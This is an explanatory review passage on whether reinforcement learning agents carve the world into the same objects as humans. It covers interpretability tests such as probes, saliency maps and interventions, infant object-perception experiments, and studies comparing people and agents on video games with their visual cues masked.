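# Do reinforcement learning agents divide the world into the same objects as humans?

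## The question and how it can be tested

In the video game Pong, two paddles at opposite edges of the screen knock a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle. Someone who plays well can name the objects that matter, which are the ball and the two paddles. A neural network that takes in pixels and outputs "up", "down" or "stay" can, with enough practice, play at least as well, but we can't tell from its score whether anything inside the network represents the ball.

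In this research, an *ontology* is the set of things and properties that a mind or system uses to represent the world. A person's ontology of Pong includes a ball. Experiments can test whether a network's does too, and researchers have run versions of this test on agents that play arcade games, cross mazes, push boxes and play Go. The question matters most to people who hope to supervise an agent by reading its internal states, because a reading labelled "ball" helps only if it corresponds to what the reader means by a ball.

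### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. At each step the agent observes the current *state* of the game, picks an *action* and gets a *reward*, which in Pong is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 the rest of the time. The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

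$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots]$$

Here γ is a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point a hundred steps later counts for about 0.37 of a point now. In a deep RL agent, a neural network computes the policy or the value. *Learning to Play Pong using Policy Gradient Learning* (2018) also lists the option of computing a separate value for each action in each state. Training slightly adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely.

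Agents that play from the screen usually process the image first with a convolutional network. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter responds to one local pattern wherever it appears. Later layers combine these responses into a list of numbers, and weighted sums of that list give the action scores and the value. The values of the internal units for a given input are the network's *activations*, and most experiments on agents' objects are attempts to interpret them.

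Nothing in this procedure mentions a ball. The reward is a single number, and any internal arrangement that earns it will do.

### Four tests

A test should look for an *object-like unit*, which is an internal variable, or group of variables, that follows one thing across changes of place, view and context, and that the agent uses. An agent can meet some parts of this definition without meeting the others, so it helps to consider each part separately.

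1. Reading: can an observer recover the object, say the ball's height, from the activations?
2. Use: does the agent's behaviour depend on that information?
3. Following: does the same unit go on tracking the object when it moves, changes colour, appears from another angle or passes behind something?
4. Boundary: does the agent separate one thing from another where people do?

The philosophy paper *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The last criterion can be tested by changing the activations. If a unit represents the ball's height, then writing a false height into it should make the agent move the paddle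 to where the ball would be at that height.

The boundary test is the hardest to run, and it doesn't reduce to the other three. An agent could have a single unit that encodes how far the ball is above its own paddle. The unit would read +5, and the agent would move up, whether the ball is at height 9 and the paddle at 4 or the ball is at 6 and the paddle at 1. The agent's actions would depend on the ball, but no part of the agent would represent the ball alone, and an observer could not recover the ball's height from that unit. People divide the scene differently, and even infants treat a body that moves as a whole as one object.

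### The tools, on a toy agent

A made-up Pong agent shows what each tool measures. Its last layer has three units, which hold the heights of the ball, the opponent's paddle and its own paddle, on a scale from 0 to 10. Its score for "up" is the second unit minus the third, so the weight on the first unit is zero. The agent goes up if the score is positive and down if it is negative.

| Frame | Unit 1: ball | Unit 2: opponent's paddle | Unit 3: own paddle | Score for "up" | Action |
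|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 5 | −2 | down |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | +3 | up |
| C | 7 | 6 | 8 | −2 | down |
| D | 9 | 8 | 4 | +4 | up |

In all four frames the agent moves towards the ball. It does so by following the opponent, who is also following the ball.

A *linear probe* is a small classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity from a weighted sum of a network's activations while the network stays frozen. In the toy agent, a probe with weight 1 on the first unit and 0 on the others predicts the ball's height without error. The agent therefore passes the reading test, even though this information has no effect on its behavior.

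If we delete the first unit and train the probe on the second alone, the best fit is 1.39 times the height of the opponent's paddle minus 1.80, and it still accounts for 98% of the variation in the ball's height. The probe now relies on the paddle usually following the ball, and the network may not represent the ball at all. Testing the probe on frames where the paddle is far from the ball's height would reveal this. With the ball at 9 and the paddle at 2, the probe puts the ball at about 1.

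Probes can also succeed because they are flexible enough to fit almost anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the usual safeguard, which is a control task. Researchers give the inputs random labels, train the same kind of probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels.

*Saliency maps* colour the parts of the image that an output is sensitive to. Some methods compute the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, and others blur or hide a patch and measure how much the output changes. Hiding the ball from the toy agent changes nothing, while hiding the opponent's paddle changes the score, so a good map would be dark over the ball. However, Barez and colleagues point to findings that gradient maps can highlight features a network is insensitive to, and that different methods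 can produce substantially different maps for the same input.

An *intervention* changes something and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. To remove what a probe reads, one subtracts from the activations *h* their component along the probe's direction *w*:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In frame D, when *w* is the ball direction, this erasure turns (9, 8, 4) into (0, 8, 4). The score stays at +4 and the agent still goes up. When *w* is the opponent's direction, the result is (9, 0, 4), the score falls to −4 and the agent goes down. Another version of the test replaces the value with one from a different frame instead of erasing it. If an intervention doesn't change the agent's action, the agent may still use the information, because the network may store a second copy elsewhere.

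Experimenters can also leave the network alone and *change the environment*. If they freeze the opponent's paddle at 2 in frame D, the score becomes 2 − 4 = −2, so the toy agent moves down, away from the ball. Real Pong agents do roughly the same, since they estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). Biologists have long reasoned the same way. In the review *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which frogs kept up their prey-catching behavior when worms were replaced with cardboard cut-outs of roughly the same shape and motion, which suggests that the frogs use only the features the two share. The review also notes that an animal in an unnatural situation may fall back on a mechanism it doesn't usually use, and this caveat applies to agents too.

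The last tool, *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), compares two tables of distances between the same frames. One table lists how far apart each pair of frames is in the agent's activations, and the other lists how far apart they are on some human description, such as the ball's height. For example, frames A and B differ by 2 in ball height and by √(2² + 1² + 4²) ≈ 4.6 in activations. Four frames give six pairs, and the correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.79. If the second table uses the height of the opponent's paddle instead, the correlation is 0.76. The correlation is slightly higher for the ball, which the agent ignores, than for the paddle, which it relies on. RSA can't distinguish the feature the agent uses from the one it ignores because it doesn't measure what happens downstream of the activations. Baker and colleagues likewise group RSA with linear decoding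 as a method that concerns information a system *could* use, and say that only causal evidence shows that the system does use it.

### Information that networks hold and don't use

Probes can detect information that a trained network doesn't need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and then probed for tense on other sentences. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% for the same type trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from word vectors that had already been trained on text. When the team started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy on tense fell to between 60%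 and 63%, still above chance.

The gap still appeared in newer designs six years later. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a small network that solves Sudoku and mazes by revising its answer over many passes. By the last pass, probes could read facts such as "this row breaks the rules" with about 90% accuracy, but removing the probe directions hurt performance no more than removing random ones.

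Neither of those networks learned from reward. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, ran the equivalent experiment on RL agents, using tasks in which a probe might read the state from an agent's activations even if the agent doesn't use it or scores poorly. Each task is a hidden machine that moves between a few states as symbols arrive. The agent sees the symbols, chooses about half of them itself, and earns a reward only if the machine ends in an accepting state. On a task that accepts sequences ending in 101, probes recovered the machine's state well, although the agents played poorly. Allchin then edited the activations along the probe's direction and counted how often the agent switched to the correct action for the edited state. Across five training runs, the rate ranged from 0.04 to 0.47, compared with 0.04 to 0.07 for random edits of the same size. In two of the five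 runs, the probe-based edits did no better than random ones. So the same training procedure can produce some agents that use the state and others that show no sign of using it.

Allchin's results also suggest that good play doesn't usually depend on a shortcut (a cue that goes with success in training but isn't what the task is about). The agents fell short of the threshold for learning the state on 106 of 153 randomly generated automata, and they still earned at least 85% of the best possible reward on only 2 of those 106. But these automata offer an agent few cues besides the state itself, whereas many things on a game screen move together, so shortcuts are probably more common in Pong.

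The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of tool. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models (learned predictors of what the agent will observe next, given its actions) on the game Breakout. In one of them, a linear probe explained 85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position, while a probe on the raw pixels did worse than guessing the average. The network had evidently made the ball's position easier to read out. For the player's paddle, the probe on raw pixels already explained 99.9%, so finding the paddle in the activations doesn't show that the network did the same for it. Zhang also pushed the activations along the probe directions, and larger pushes changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the model uses those directions, because larger pushes in almost any direction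 would probably change the predictions more, and the experiment had no random direction for comparison. It also didn't check whether the predicted ball moved to the right place.

Showing that an agent follows an object takes more than one kind of evidence. In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) trained small humanoid robots to play one-against-one football from a head-mounted camera, with no reward for looking at the ball. A linear readout from the frozen policy network located the ball accurately, even after the robot had kicked it out of view. This result alone passes only the reading test. When only its head joints could move, the robot also turned its camera to follow moving balls of various colours and sizes. That is decent evidence of use and of following, though the training had varied the ball's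 colour, and a separate network that scored the robot's play during training received the ball's true position.

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined well enough to label data for. A successful probe therefore doesn't settle where an agent draws the boundaries between objects. A probe trained to detect balls may still score well if the agent's own unit is "whatever is about to cross my edge of the screen", and the mismatch will show only in frames where the two descriptions disagree.

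### Agents that start from text

Most of the evidence on these four tests concerns networks trained from scratch on reward. Today's strongest agents are instead language models that developers have trained further by RL, including large reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These models learn human categories from a huge amount of human writing before RL begins, and in that writing "ball" and "paddle" are different words with different uses. If an agent trained from scratch fails to separate the ball from the paddle, that is therefore weak evidence that a language model would fail too.

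There is little direct evidence on whether the inherited categories also steer what the model does after RL. In a small trial with Qwen2.5 language models, Allchin found that the hidden state was partly readable before RL began and stayed readable during training, at least on short sequences. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) applies probes and RSA to robot controllers that take instructions in words. It reads an object's physical properties separately at the words that name it, the camera images and the motor commands. That design could show how far a category persists from the instruction towards the movement, but only interventions could show that the movement depends on the category.

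## The objects infants start with

To test whether an agent divides the world into the same objects as people, we first need to know how people divide it. Adults are awkward to study because they already have words for things like cups and saucers and have handled thousands of them. Developmental psychologists study infants instead. Four-month-olds can't talk and can barely reach, but they already divide what they see into objects, mostly by what moves together.

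### The looking-time method

Infants look less and less at a display they see repeatedly. In the *habituation* method, experimenters repeat a display until looking time has fallen by about half, then show two new displays. Infants usually look longer at the one that differs more from what they saw before, so experimenters compare the looking times to infer what the infants took the first display to contain.

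In the *violation-of-expectation* method, researchers show infants one event that fits an expectation about the world and one that violates it. If infants reliably look longer at the second event, and the experiment has appropriate controls, researchers take this as evidence that infants hold the expectation (Baillargeon, Li and colleagues, 2009, *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*).

Both methods need a baseline, since infants may look longer at two toys than at one just because two are more interesting. A long look is also ambiguous in both methods, because it can mean that a display is new, that it seems impossible, or that the infant is still taking in something familiar. Most groups in the experiments below had only 12 to 16 infants, so results near the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.05) are only weak evidence.

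### A rod behind a block

In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed four-month-olds a rod with a block in front of its middle. The two visible ends slid from side to side together. Once the infants had habituated, the experimenters removed the block and showed them a complete rod and a broken rod with a 10 cm gap where the block had been. Infants who had seen the two ends as one object should find the complete rod familiar and the broken one new.

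The table gives the increase in looking time, in seconds, from the last habituation trial to the first showing of each test rod. It also includes a second experiment, in which nothing moved.

| What infants saw first | Complete rod | Broken rod |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends moving together behind the block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Only the top end moving (baseline) | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Still rod behind the block | 3.5 | 4.6 |
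| Still complete rod in front of the block | −0.1 | 8.9 |
| Still broken rod in front of the block | 2.1 | −2.0 |

Infants in the first row treated the complete rod as familiar and looked longer at the broken one. Half of them had been watching two separate pieces with the gap hidden behind the block, so they were inferring a connection that didn't exist. Most of the effect came from the first pair of test trials.

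When the rod stood still, infants showed no preference. Adults see one rod in that case too, because the ends line up and have the same colour. In a third experiment, infants looked longer at two short pieces whose gap was larger than the area the block had covered, so they had noticed the ends. They seem to have had no definite view about the hidden part.

*Principles of Object Perception* (Spelke, 1990) reviews follow-up experiments on which kind of motion matters. In one, infants sat in a chair that moved from side to side. They saw a connected rod when the rod moved with the chair, which kept its image still in their field of view, but not when the rod stood still and its image moved. The relevant motion is therefore that of surfaces in space. In other experiments, infants held two rings under a cloth, one in each hand. They treated rings that moved independently as two objects and rings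 that moved rigidly together as one, whether or not the linked rings matched in material, weight, texture and shape.

### Spelke's four principles

Spelke proposed that infants first represent visible surfaces in three dimensions and then group those surfaces into objects according to four principles.

- *Cohesion*: two surface points lie on the same object only if a path of connected surface points links them. One object is a body whose parts stay joined. A gap, or one part sliding against another, means two objects.
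- *Boundedness*: two surface points lie on distinct objects only if no such path links them. Surfaces that touch and don't move separately count as one object, so a cup resting on a saucer is a single thing.
- *Rigidity*: infants interpret objects as moving rigidly if they can. Two surfaces that move rigidly in different ways count as two objects, unless the infant can see something flexible joining them.
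- *No action at a distance*: infants interpret separated objects as moving independently if they can. Two surfaces that move rigidly together, with no visible gap between them, count as one object, like the ends of the rod.

The first two principles together define an object as a connected set of surface points. Cohesion means that a connected path links any two points on the same object. Boundedness is the converse, that any two points linked by such a path are on the same object. The other two principles settle cases in which the infant can't see whether a path exists.

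Spelke derives two further rules from these. The first is that an object moves along a continuous path, because its points must stay connected over time. The second is that two objects can't pass through each other, because no surface point can belong to two objects and infants represent at most one surface point at each place. Spelke (1994) later restated the scheme as cohesion, continuity and contact.

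The principles don't divide the world into the same objects as adults do. A horse and its rider touch and move together, so they count as one object. A bikini that nobody is wearing counts as two, although adults have one word for it. Some later evidence complicates the claim that young infants rely only on motion and gaps. *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (Rutar, Markelius et al., 2025) cites findings that infants of three to four months are also sensitive to proximity and to surfaces sharing a common region.

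### A box behind a screen

The psychologist Jean Piaget found that infants younger than about nine months don't lift a cloth to get a toy they have just seen go under it. He concluded that for them a vanished object is "a mere image which reenters the void as soon as it vanishes". But searching requires an infant to combine two actions, lifting and grasping, and young infants may fail only because they can't yet do this.

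Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, avoided the problem by measuring how long infants looked. Their 21 infants, with a mean age of five months and 12 days, first watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, touched it at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, as though the box were gone, and returned to reveal the box intact.

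The impossible event repeated the motion that the infants had grown bored with, so if they simply preferred new motions, they would have looked longer at the possible event. They looked longer at the impossible one (p = 0.0004). In a control experiment, the box stood to one side of the screen's path, and the 22 infants showed no overall preference.

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, tested whether surprise explained infants' looking times. They habituated 36 infants to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a swing that stopped at a block, or a full swing seemingly through a block. All the infants then saw all three events, plus a 120-degree swing with no block. If passing through a solid block is surprising, infants should look longer at that event whatever they saw first. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that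 novelty and familiarity determined the looking times.

The original control experiment doesn't fully answer them. Infants in the control had about three times as long to look at the box before testing began, so the two experiments differed in more than the box's position. The rotating screen is disputed evidence for object permanence, and experiments in which infants have to keep track of how many things are hidden give better support.

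### Object files and piles of sand

Someone who follows several hidden things needs a separate record for each. Psychologists who study adult attention call such a record an *object file*. The visual system opens a file for a thing, keeps the file attached to the thing as it moves, and updates the file with features such as colour. The file can stay the same even when all the features recorded in it change. Of the concepts in this literature, the object file is the closest to an object-like unit.

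*Objects are individuals but stuff doesn't count* (Huntley-Fenner, Carey and Solimando, 2002) lists three reasons to think infants use object files too. Like adults, infants can follow only a few things at once. They prioritize where things are and how they move over what they look like. They do worse when a task requires more updates to memory. Rips and Hespos (2015) put the infants' limit at three hidden objects.

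The same experimenters tested which things infants assign an object file. Eight-month-olds saw one item on a stage. A screen rose to hide it, a second item went down behind the screen, and the screen dropped to reveal either one item or two. Some infants saw rigid cones coated in sand, which at rest looked exactly like piles of sand. Others saw real sand poured from a cup, or soft cloth-covered lumps that changed shape on the way down.

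With the rigid cones, 14 of 16 infants looked relatively longer at the single item than in baseline trials, which suggests they expected two. Only 8 of 14 did so with the soft lumps, and 6 of 16 with the sand. Infants may have thought the two portions had merged, so a second experiment put each item behind its own screen. Infants then succeeded with the soft lumps but still failed with the sand. The result for the rigid cones was weaker than in the first experiment (p = 0.06).

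Marshall Haith, Leslie Cohen and other critics of this method argued that infants in such studies remember the last picture they saw and respond to how familiar the next one is, with no idea of hidden objects. But infants in the sand and rigid-cone groups behaved differently, although they had seen practically the same picture before the screen came up. Huntley-Fenner and colleagues also point to an experiment by Chiang and Wynn, in which infants who had seen a pyramid of blocks come apart and go back together failed to track such pyramids behind screens, although they succeeded with pyramids that had stayed whole. In both experiments, the infants' responses depended on what had happened to the thing earlier, which a static picture doesn't show.

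In an experiment with 88 infants, Hespos, Dora and colleagues (2012) found that infants can register changes in a substance such as sand (*Infants Make Quantity Discriminations for Substances*). So infants appear to represent how much sand there is without representing two piles as separate objects.

### Telling objects apart by kind

Suppose a duck comes out from the left side of a screen and goes back, and then a ball does the same on the right. An adult concludes that at least two things are behind the screen, because ducks don't turn into balls. This inference requires what philosophers call a *sortal*, a concept that determines what counts as one thing and when it is still the same thing. "Duck" is a sortal. Psychologists also treat "object" as a sortal, meaning a body that holds together and moves continuously.

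In *Infants' Metaphysics*, Xu and Carey (1996) tested when infants can make the inference. They removed the screen to reveal either one toy or two and measured looking times, given below in seconds. Infants who expect two toys should look longer at one toy, relative to two, than they did at baseline.

| Age and what infants saw | Baseline: one toy / two toys | Test: one toy / two toys |
|---|---|---|
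| 10 months: identical toys from two screens, none crossing the gap | 3.8 / 4.7 | 9.3 / 7.5 |
| 10 months: different toys from one screen, one at a time | 8.3 / 11.7 | 7.3 / 10.3 |
| 10 months: the same, after seeing both toys together | 8.3 / 11.7 | 6.7 / 6.8 |
| 10 months: familiar things, one at a time | 6.6 / 9.1 | 6.9 / 10.7 |
| 12 months: familiar things, one at a time | 8.1 / 11.5 | 8.7 / 7.7 |

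Ten-month-olds could tell that there were two toys when the toys' locations and paths showed it, but not when the only evidence was the difference between, say, a duck and a ball. They failed even with a familiar bottle, ball, cup and book, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the failure. Inattention doesn't explain it either, because infants got bored when they saw duck after duck but not when they saw a duck and a ball in alternation. They noticed the difference but didn't conclude that there were two objects. Infants drew that conclusion by 12 months.

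Xu and Carey took this as support for the *object-first hypothesis*, which says that infants have the general sortal "object" before they have "ball" or "cup". Experiments with other methods fit this hypothesis. In *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000) let infants reach into a box and measured how many things they expected inside by how persistently they searched. Again, infants could use kinds or properties only at around 12 months. In *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation*, Xu, Carey and Welch (1999) showed infants a toy duck standing on a toy car. Ten-month-olds treated the pair as two things only if they had seen the duck move separately, whereas 12-month-olds did so even without seeing it move.

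Teresa Wilcox and Renée Baillargeon argued that Xu and Carey had underestimated younger infants because their task required infants to remember a whole sequence of events and then match it to a still display. *Object individuation in young infants* (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998) used an easier test, in which infants only had to judge an event as it unfolded. In this test, one object goes behind a screen and a different one comes out. If the screen is too narrow to hide both, an infant who thinks there are two objects should find the event odd, and infants well under 10 months do look longer at it.

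Another explanation for that result is that infants might look longer because one thing has impossibly changed its shape, without thinking that there are two things. Lin and colleagues (2024) describe young infants' responses in this way. Infants detect a violation when a large ball goes behind a narrow screen and a small one comes out, yet they fail to use the same features to tell objects apart. On this account, both sides have sound data, and noticing a feature is a separate ability from using it to count things. Similarly, a probe could read a thing's colour perfectly from an agent that still confuses that thing with another.

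It's also unclear what the 12-month-olds use to tell objects apart. Xu and Carey acknowledge that their infants may have relied on a bottle's shape rather than on its being a bottle. In *Fourteen-Month-Old Infants Infer the Continuous Identity of Objects*, Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) concluded that slightly older infants can use causal properties that aren't visible, which surface features alone can't explain.

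### What changes with age and language

Humans divide the world into objects differently at different ages. According to Spelke's *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024), newborns see a rod moving behind a block as connected only when it moves in rapid jumps, as under a strobe light. Johnson and colleagues put the first documented successes with the usual, smoothly moving rod at two to four months. In research Spelke reviewed in 1990, infants began to use the alignment and matching colour of a still object's visible parts between five and seven months. Infants begin to use object kinds at around a year.

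Spelke argued that the later abilities add to the earlier ones without replacing them. A child must pick out some objects, by their cohesion and motion, before learning from them that objects tend to have smooth edges and uniform colour. Agents trained by reward have no such starting point unless a designer supplies one, and what they learn about depends on what earns reward.

The shift between 10 and 12 months coincides with infants' first words. In Xu and Carey's experiments, parents reported that 11 of 13 twelve-month-olds understood at least two of the words "ball", "bottle", "book" and "cup", compared with 10 of 23 ten-month-olds. The timing suggests a link, but either change could cause the other, or something else could cause both.

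Learning words also changes which features children use to group things. If an adult calls a U-shaped wooden block a "dax" and asks for another dax, a young child tends to choose a U-shaped thing, even if it differs in size or material. This *shape bias* is weak in toddlers who know few nouns and grows as their vocabulary does. It applies mainly to solid things. Barner and Snedeker (2006) cite evidence that two-year-olds learning English distinguish objects from substances when they apply a new word to other things, before they have mastered the grammatical difference between "a cup" and "some sand".

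Languages mark that distinction differently. English speakers count dishes, while French speakers use the mass noun *la vaisselle*. Mandarin appears to have no count nouns, and Yudja, a language of Brazil, appears to have no mass nouns. English and Japanese speakers both mostly class complex solid things by shape, but for simple solid lumps, English speakers rely more on shape and Japanese speakers more on material. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought children need to learn this grammar before they can think in terms of countable objects. Carey (1994), in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world?*, argues against him, citing evidence that infants already track individual bodies. The review *Concepts of objects and substances in language* (2019) likewise finds that infants draw the distinction very early and that learning the grammar doesn't seem to change it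 much. Language seems to affect only the borderline cases.

### Is it knowledge?

Spelke and Carey regard these abilities as *core knowledge*. In *What Babies Know* (2022), Spelke describes six systems of core knowledge, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. She places them between perception and belief because they work automatically and from birth, as perception does, but concern things that nobody can see directly, as beliefs do. One example is the solidity of an object that nothing has touched. Spelke also argues that humans share these systems with many other animals.

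Spelke thinks the newborns' trouble with the rod is compatible with knowledge from birth. She takes their success with rapid jumps as a sign that the processing starts in the superior colliculus, an evolutionarily old structure below the cortex, because sensitivity to such jumps is typical of it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because she can attribute a failure at birth to immature vision and a success to core knowledge.

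*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 25 commentaries on the book in 2024. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that calling core knowledge an innate product of evolution leaves out how it develops in an individual. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, agree with Spelke that some concepts are innate but think six systems are too few. Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, lists the borders between core knowledge, perception and thought among the questions the commentaries raise.

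Comparing agents with people depends less on whether these abilities count as knowledge than on whether the experiments describe infants' divisions correctly. The evidence that infants track objects by place and path is fairly good, since looking and manual search agree and the sand studies rule out the simplest perceptual account. *Object Perception and Object-Directed Reaching in Infancy* (von Hofsten and Spelke, 1985) adds reaching as a third measure: five-month-olds reached for groups of surfaces rather than for whichever surface was nearest, smallest or moving. The origin of these abilities does affect what to expect from a network that starts with random weights. If infants learn these divisions from a few months of watching, an agent might learn them too, given suitable experience, but if evolution supplied them, reward on a single game seems unlikely to be enough.

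### Properties to check in an agent

Rutar and colleagues warn that AI benchmarks can detect isolated aspects of object understanding but can't show whether a system combines them. The checks below should therefore apply to the same internal unit wherever possible. Most games are two-dimensional, so "connected" has to mean connected on the screen, a looser standard than the one infants use.

- A thing that moves as a whole has one unit, even while something covers its middle.
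- Two things that touch get separate units once they move separately.
- Two identical things in different places have two units.
- The unit follows a continuous path and persists while the thing is out of sight.
- The agent expects solid things to block each other, including hidden ones.
- The unit survives a change of colour or shape along a continuous path.
- Loose stuff, such as sand or water, has an amount but no fixed number of units.
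- For a comparison with people older than about a year, a difference in kind is enough to separate two things that never appear together.

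## People and agents learning unfamiliar video games

Adults bring far more knowledge to a new game than the basic understanding of objects they had as infants. They expect keys to open doors and spikes to hurt, and they act on these expectations within seconds. A deep RL agent usually starts from random weights, so it has no such expectations. Researchers have measured how much these expectations matter by redrawing a game to remove the cues people usually rely on, and by having people and agents work out the rules of games in which every object is a coloured square.

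### A platform game with its cues removed

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a browser game in which the player moves a figure along platforms and up ladders, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Touching a pink monster, landing on spikes or falling off the lowest platform restarts the game. The only reward is +1 for reaching the door with the key. Players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but nobody told them the goal.

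The team then redrew the game in several ways, keeping the layout, the rules and the shortest solution the same. In one version, they masked the objects' meanings by replacing the key, door, monster, spikes and ladders with blocks of plain colour. In another, they swapped the meanings, so that the monster and spikes looked like coins and ice cream, while the key and door looked like spikes and enemies. In the *decoy* version, a coloured block stood on every space of every platform. Most of the blocks did nothing, and players couldn't see which ones mattered.

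Other versions masked what psychologists call *affordances*, the actions that a thing makes possible. The team filled the empty space with textures like those of the platforms and ladders, so players couldn't see where to stand or climb. To mask *similarity* as well, they gave every platform and ladder a different texture, so learning about one ladder didn't help players spot the next.

Each version had 120 players from the online job site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and nobody played more than one version. The table gives averages.

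| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Meanings masked | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Meanings swapped | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Meanings masked, objects hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Affordances masked | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Affordances and similarity masked | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| All these cues removed | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

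Knowing what objects mean seems to help people mainly by letting them guess the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When the objects' meanings were masked, only 42 of the 120 players did.

In the version with no cues, players' paths looked almost random. So many people gave up that the team raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. Sessions stopped at 30 minutes, so the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty. Changes to the physics and controls slowed players much less. When the team turned the screen 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways, the average time was about 3 minutes, and reversing the arrow keys had a similar effect.

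Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important thing people bring to a new game is the idea that visibly distinct things are worth exploring. They rank similarity second, ahead of meanings and affordances. This ranking is less secure than the table suggests, because some versions of the game include the changes made in others. Masking meanings added 2.5 minutes, and adding decoys to that version added another 3.4. Masking affordances added 2.9 minutes, and masking similarity as well added another 2.9. Objects rank above similarity mainly because players died more often in the decoy version.

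People playing the decoy version can still see objects, such as a row of coloured blocks. But they can't tell which ones matter, so they have no reason to walk to one block before another.

The ranking roughly matches the order in which children acquire the same kinds of knowledge. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that two-month-old infants expect objects to move as connected, bounded wholes, and that infants start grouping things by similarity at three to five months. Children recognise individual objects quickly by 18 to 24 months, and can tell a walkable step from a cliff at about 18 months. The match is suggestive, but a random ranking of these four kinds of knowledge would put objects first and similarity second one time in twelve. The match also relies on a loose sense of "object", because young infants find objects mostly by their motion and the gaps between them, while a masked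 key in this game is a motionless patch of colour.

### An agent that didn't slow down

The re-drawn games might just have been harder to see, so Dubey and colleagues trained an RL agent on similar versions. Visual clutter should slow even an agent that knows nothing about keys or ladders, but the loss of familiar meanings shouldn't.

Standard RL methods failed because the only reward comes at the end, and an agent acting at random almost never gets there. So the team used a *curiosity-driven* agent, which gives itself extra reward for reaching situations it failed to predict. In an early comparison on a small game with a robot and a princess, 40 people took just under a minute and about 3,000 actions to finish. Another 40 people played the same game with unfamiliar textures and needed about 2 minutes and 6,500 actions. The agent needed about 4 million actions for either version.

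Masking meanings, affordances or the distinction between objects and decoys didn't significantly change how long the agent took to learn the game. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which has a built-in bias toward visual similarity.

These results are weaker than the human ones. The full game was too hard for the agent, so it played a smaller one. The averages cover only five successful training runs per version, so they wouldn't show whether decoys made the agent fail more often. With five runs, a real slowdown could also fail to reach statistical significance.

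The bigger limit, for the question of which objects agents represent, is that the team trained a new agent on each version of the game. The comparison therefore measures an agent's prior knowledge, and a network with random weights has little. It doesn't show what the network has learned to represent after 4 million actions. By then it may have a unit that tracks the key, or it may only react to local textures, and the learning times are consistent with both.

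Prior knowledge can also make people play worse. In another small game with a robot and a princess, the team hid rewards in the empty space. All 30 people assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### An agent that starts with objects

If people learn quickly because of what they already know, an agent with similar knowledge should learn quickly too. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues built such an agent, EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). They call the approach *theory-based* RL because the agent's world model is a set of explicit causal rules, like a person's informal theory of how a game works.

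EMPA never sees pixels. At each step it receives a list of the objects on the screen, with their classes and positions. It also has a language for writing rules, a restricted form of the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). A theory in this language has three parts:

- how each class of object moves by itself, for example at random or in pursuit of another class;
- what happens when objects of two classes touch, chosen from 14 kinds of effect such as destroying, teleporting or collecting;
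- which class of object has to disappear from the screen for the player to win or lose.

The designers wrote the rule that only contact can cause an event into the agent by hand. This rule is close to Spelke's principle of no action at a distance.

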